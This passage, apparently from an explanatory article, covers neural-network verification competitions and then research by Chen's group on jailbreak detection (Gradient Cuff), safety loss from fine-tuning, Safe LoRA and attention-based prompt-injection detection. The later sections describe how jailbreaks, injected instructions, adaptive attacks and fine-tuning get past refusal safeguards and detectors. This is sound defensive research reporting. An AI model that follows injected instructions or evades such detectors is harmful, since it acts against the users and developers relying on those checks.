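
The main line of development has since moved away from IBM. It builds on auto_LiRPA, a library that computes CROWN-style bounds for almost any architecture, including Transformers. The verifier built on this library, alpha-beta-CROWN, reduces the slack in two ways. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the alpha part adjusts the slopes to get the best final bound. The beta part lets the verifier split a neuron into cases. For the neuron with a range from −1 to 3, one case covers sums below zero, where the output is exactly 0, and the other covers sums above zero, where it is exactly y. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

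Huan Zhang, CROWN's joint first author, has led much of this work. The original team came from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA, and won the top-score award at the neural-network verification competition (VNN-COMP, 2021). Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now develops the verifier. The verifier placed first of seven ranked tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and first of 13 in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

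The competition gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and takes away 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. The winning team proposed at least six of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, which may have helped it, but CROWN's methods also appear in rival tools. The runner-up, vibecheck, adjusts its slopes the same way as alpha-CROWN. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

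The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. The Transformers that classify images had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The Illinois team made them shallow and narrow because Transformers are so hard to verify. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Another benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so there are far fewer directions in which the input can change.

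Rounding, which Goodfellow raised as an objection to CLEVER, also affects the proofs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with limited precision, so the two can give different results very close to a decision boundary. The 2026 rules therefore require counterexamples to be checked in one fixed software environment, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle which arithmetic is right.

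Engineers can now run the verifier from MATLAB, a standard software package. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, applies it to networks that give aircraft steering advice to avoid collisions.

### Small changes around one input

Even a perfect certificate of this kind covers only one image and changes below a certain size in a chosen norm. Rotating the image or putting a sticker on a stop sign may far exceed that limit, so a network certified on every image in a test set could still fail on the road.

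The limit comes from the question being tested, and the same methods can test other properties. Liu and colleagues define verification as proving that every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. A ball around a photograph is one choice of X, but in principle the sets can have any shape. The competition already includes broader properties. Some tasks require a network's estimate of the remaining life of aircraft parts to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. Others concern the stability of a drone's controller throughout a region of its possible states.

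For images, one approach is to put a generator network in front of the network being tested, as a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing system does. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the controller. A proof over a range of these inputs covers every image the generator can produce from them, however much the pixels differ. It covers what a real camera would record only if the generator reproduces those images faithfully, and the proof doesn't establish that it does. Larger sets of images are also harder to verify, and someone must first define them mathematically. That is feasible for an aircraft's position and heading, but nobody has such a definition for every picture that a person would recognize as a stop sign.

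## What has Chen's group contributed to the safety of language models?

Since 2023, Chen and his collaborators have also worked on language models, and some of their defences reuse ideas from the research on images. The earlier tools don't work directly on text, because text is discrete. ZOO raises one number in an image by 0.0001 and compares the outputs. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so it can't be changed by such a small amount. Norms are also a poor guide to how much a change to a text matters, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a page of preamble may leave the request the same.

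The success of an attack is also harder to define for a language model. An image classifier chooses from a fixed set of classes, so anyone can see whether an attack has changed the label. A language model's answer can be any length, and whether it is harmful depends on its content and the request, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge it.

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to a particular job. This changes the model's weights, so it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

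### Detecting jailbreaks from the model's refusals

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a jailbreak prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use this to detect jailbreaks. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

f(x) = 1 − (the share of answers to x that are refusals)

and estimate it by generating ten answers and searching them for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Three refusals out of ten give a loss of 0.7.

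Gradient Cuff first blocks any prompt with a loss below 0.5, meaning the model refuses it more often than not. A successful jailbreak passes this check, so the second step tests how stable the model's compliance is. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that, unlike a word, can be changed slightly. Hu and colleagues found that small random changes to the embeddings of a jailbreak prompt tend to make the model refuse it, while the model still answers ordinary queries changed in the same way. The loss is therefore steeper around jailbreaks, and Gradient Cuff blocks a prompt if the length of the estimated gradient exceeds a threshold.

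Backpropagation can't compute this gradient because it can't pass through random sampling and a keyword search, so Gradient Cuff uses the zeroth-order estimate that AutoZOOM uses to attack images. It adds a random direction, scaled by 0.02, to every token's embedding, divides the resulting change in the loss by 0.02, and combines the results from several directions. The defender needs access to the embeddings, so only the developer can use the method on a closed model. A full check requires 110 answers, ten for the original prompt and ten for each of ten directions. Generating them in batches reduces the delay. In one test, generating ten times as many answers took only 1.3 times as long.

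The gradient estimate is noisy because, with ten answers, f moves in steps of 0.1, and dividing by 0.02 turns one changed answer into a difference of 5. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two estimates of f will often differ by 0.1 or 0.2 by chance, whereas a prompt that the model never refuses gives 1.0 both times. The gradient step may therefore detect prompts that the model is undecided about, as well as prompts where the loss is truly steep. Hu and colleagues prove that using more answers and more directions reduces the error in the gradient. Unlike CROWN's certified bounds, their theorem doesn't guarantee that any attack will fail.

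Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. They disguised 100 harmful requests with each of six attack methods and measured false alarms on 100 ordinary queries. They set the threshold on separate queries, allowing at most 5% false alarms. The table compares Gradient Cuff with its first step alone and with two defences that require extra training.

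| Defence | Llama-2: jailbreaks refused | Llama-2: false alarms | Vicuna: jailbreaks refused | Vicuna: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Gradient Cuff | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| LLaMA-Guard | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| Safe-Decoding | 95.5% | 8.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% |

On Llama-2, most of the protection comes from asking the model several times. The gradient adds much more protection on Vicuna, which refuses less readily. Gradient Cuff also makes the model somewhat less useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Vicuna scored 46.2% with Gradient Cuff and 48.7% with a filter that blocks improbable text, though the filter caught only 40.1% of the jailbreaks. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of the prompt, caught 41.3% and lowered the MMLU score to 30.3%.

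Hu and colleagues also redesigned three of the attacks to account for the defence. In five of the six combinations of attack and model, the refusal rate fell by at most about five percentage points. In the sixth, on Vicuna, it fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. They call the reductions mild, but the refusal rate on Vicuna fell by nearly half. Hu and colleagues designed both the defence and these attacks, and the history of image defences suggests that outsiders might do more damage.

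### Keeping the safeguards through fine-tuning

Gradient Cuff depends on the model's tendency to refuse, which fine-tuning can weaken even when the user means no harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), including Chen, showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, the share of answers scored 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safety also fell with the other harmless datasets they tried.

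Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may make it less cautious. Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after Alpaca training was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original rate.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Chen, corrects the weights after fine-tuning and needs no extra data. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small update, ΔW, for selected layers. Safe LoRA requires two published versions of the model, one from before alignment training and one from after. Subtracting the first from the second gives a matrix V for each layer, which records what that training changed. These changes come from learning to follow instructions as well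 as learning to refuse.

For each layer, Safe LoRA projects the update onto the directions in V and measures the similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces the update with the projection. Suppose a layer had only two weights and alignment had changed only the first. An update of (0.3, 0.4) projects to (0.3, 0), with a similarity of 0.6. An update of (0.1, 0.5) projects to (0.1, 0), with a similarity of about 0.2. At a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would keep the first update unchanged and replace the second with (0.1, 0).

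The standard projection matrix is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues assume that V is square, so the inverse exists only if V is invertible, and the formula then gives the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. Their main results use a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. This formula rescales the update rather than truly projecting it, favouring the directions in which alignment changed the weights most, and it can shrink the whole update.

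Shrinking the update may explain one of Safe LoRA's best results. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, Llama-2 had a harmfulness score of 4.66. Safe LoRA, applied to every layer, lowered that to 1.055, and the model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The original model scored 1.058 and 6.31, so discarding the update would have worked about as well.

A better test is whether the model can learn something useful while staying safe. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two models to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 useful examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. They measured quality by how much the models' summaries overlapped with reference summaries.

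| Training | Llama-2: quality | Llama-2: harmfulness | Llama-3: quality | Llama-3: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 1.06 | 28.7% | 1.10 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 49.4% | 1.65 |
| LoRA with added safety examples | 50.2% | 1.32 | 48.9% | 1.24 |
| Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 49.0% | 1.27 |

Safe LoRA kept nearly all the gain in quality and removed most of the added harm, but adding safety examples did about as well. Safe LoRA's advantage was clearer with Alpaca, which has some 50,000 examples. Adding safety examples left Llama-2's harmfulness score at 2.04, while Safe LoRA reduced it to 1.09. A handful of safety examples probably had little influence among so much other data.

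IBM hosts the Safe LoRA code publicly. The method suits well-meaning users and companies that fine-tune models for customers, since someone who wants an unsafe model and has the weights can leave it out. Hsu and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how it works may be able to bypass it. Chen has since returned to the cause of the problem. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares the data used for alignment with the data used for fine-tuning.

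### Prompt injection and the model's attention

A prompt injection can succeed without any request that the model would refuse. If an email tells an assistant to forward a file, the instruction may be harmless except that it didn't come from the user. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines which part of the input the model is following.

Language models contain many attention heads, and each divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it draws on. Hung and colleagues measured how much of this weight goes to the user's instruction just before the model starts to answer. In some heads, this share drops when the data contains an injected instruction, which they call the distraction effect. Their method, Attention Tracker, averages the share over the heads that show the effect most clearly and flags an input when this average, the focus score, falls below a threshold.

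To find those heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and added a simple injected instruction to a copy of each. They kept a head only if its average on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the altered ones plus four standard deviations. In Llama-3, about 0.3% of the heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024.

They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one collection of attacks and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, called deepset. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a detector trained on many known injections, scored 0.97 on the first collection and 0.75 on deepset. AUROC covers all thresholds, so an operator can't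 tell from these scores how many false alarms to expect at the threshold they choose.

The method needs no extra run of the model, and Hung and colleagues call its overhead negligible, but it can use a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on an input of 2,048 tokens, although better code could reduce this.

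Kawasaki and Lee's paper, sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, also tests the defence independently. They corrected a bug in the public code and reproduced the deepset result, with an average AUROC of 0.97. They then tested the defence against attacks on agents, which are models that use tools and act on the results. The average AUROC was 0.72 on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, and 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the attacker's text sits inside realistic banking and workplace data. The AgentDojo figure comes from only 51 samples, but it is close to chance (0.5), and one of the five models scored 0.39.

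Hung and colleagues had claimed that attention heads chosen on simple sentences would work on other data, and that data length hardly mattered. In AgentDojo, where inputs are long and structured, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlap. Kawasaki and Lee also found that about 42% of the heads in one model paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it measures only drops in attention.

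Kawasaki and Lee's own version, AttnDA, uses every head and weights each by how well it separates attacks from clean inputs. It reached 0.94 when trained with AgentDojo examples, but 0.62 when trained with only the original simple sentences. The attention weights contain useful information about these attacks, but a detector needs training examples from the setting where it will be used.

Attention Tracker did better on LLMail-Inject, with an average of 0.89. The attacks in LLMail-Inject come from a competition in which people adapted their emails to fool a simulated assistant. The competitors weren't trying to evade Attention Tracker, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect an injection written to keep the focus score high. Later work on detecting injections, including *PIShield* (2025) and *AgentWatcher* (2026), cites the method, but AttnDA is the clearest case of other researchers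 building on it.

### Safety checks as hypothesis tests

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) proposes a common framework for defences of this kind. Chen defines computational safety as the set of safety problems that researchers can state as hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis might be that a prompt is legitimate, and the alternative that it is a jailbreak. The defender calculates a number from the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the number crosses a threshold. Gradient Cuff uses the length of the gradient as this number, and Attention Tracker uses the focus score. Chen applies the same scheme to unsafe fine-tuning, AI-generated content, watermarks, and whether a model saw particular data in training.

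He also matches older problems to newer ones, pairing adversarial examples with jailbreaks, and poisoned training data with malicious instructions in fine-tuning. He argues that developers therefore don't need to build safeguards for generative AI from scratch. Gradient Cuff supports this, since it reuses a gradient estimate from the image attacks. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) uses synthetic text and a margin between refusal scores to rate a language model's robustness without attacking it, as CLEVER did for image classifiers.

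The framework requires defenders to report both missed attacks and false alarms, which discourages them from advertising a detector that blocks nearly everything. In Chen's comparison of seven defences on Vicuna, for example, semantic smoothing stopped more jailbreaks than Gradient Cuff but cut the model's score for helpful answers by more than half. Chen prefers Token Highlighter, a later method from his group that finds the tokens pushing the model most strongly towards agreeing and weakens their embeddings. It balances safety and usefulness about as well as Gradient Cuff and runs much faster. None of this strictly requires the framework, and the Gradient Cuff paper had already reported both error rates.

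A low false-alarm rate can also mislead if jailbreaks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 queries are jailbreaks. At the rates measured on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff would block about 74 of them, but its 3.4% false-alarm rate would also lead it to block about 3,400 harmless queries. Almost all the queries it blocked would therefore be harmless.

A more basic difficulty is that attackers can respond to the test. A threshold's error rate is known only for prompts like those it was set on, and a jailbreaker can deliberately write different ones. Chen's answer is to include an adversary in the training. In work published in 2023, he, Hu and Ho trained RADAR, a detector of AI-written text, against a model that rewrites text to escape detection. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had played no part in the training, paraphrased the test texts, RADAR's AUROC stayed at about 0.86, while an OpenAI detector's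 fell from 0.90 to 0.63. This is good evidence that RADAR withstands paraphrasing, but other ways of disguising a text could still work.

The tests also need a way to decide which answers were harmful, which Chen calls the judge function. He acknowledges that keyword rules miss context and that AI judges can be biased, but treats improving them as outside the paper's scope. The choice of judge can change a result greatly. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca without Safe LoRA, 86.67% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, which the keyword rule counts as a successful attack. GPT-4 gave the same answers an average harmfulness score of 2.25 out of 5, so at most 31% of them can have received the worst score.
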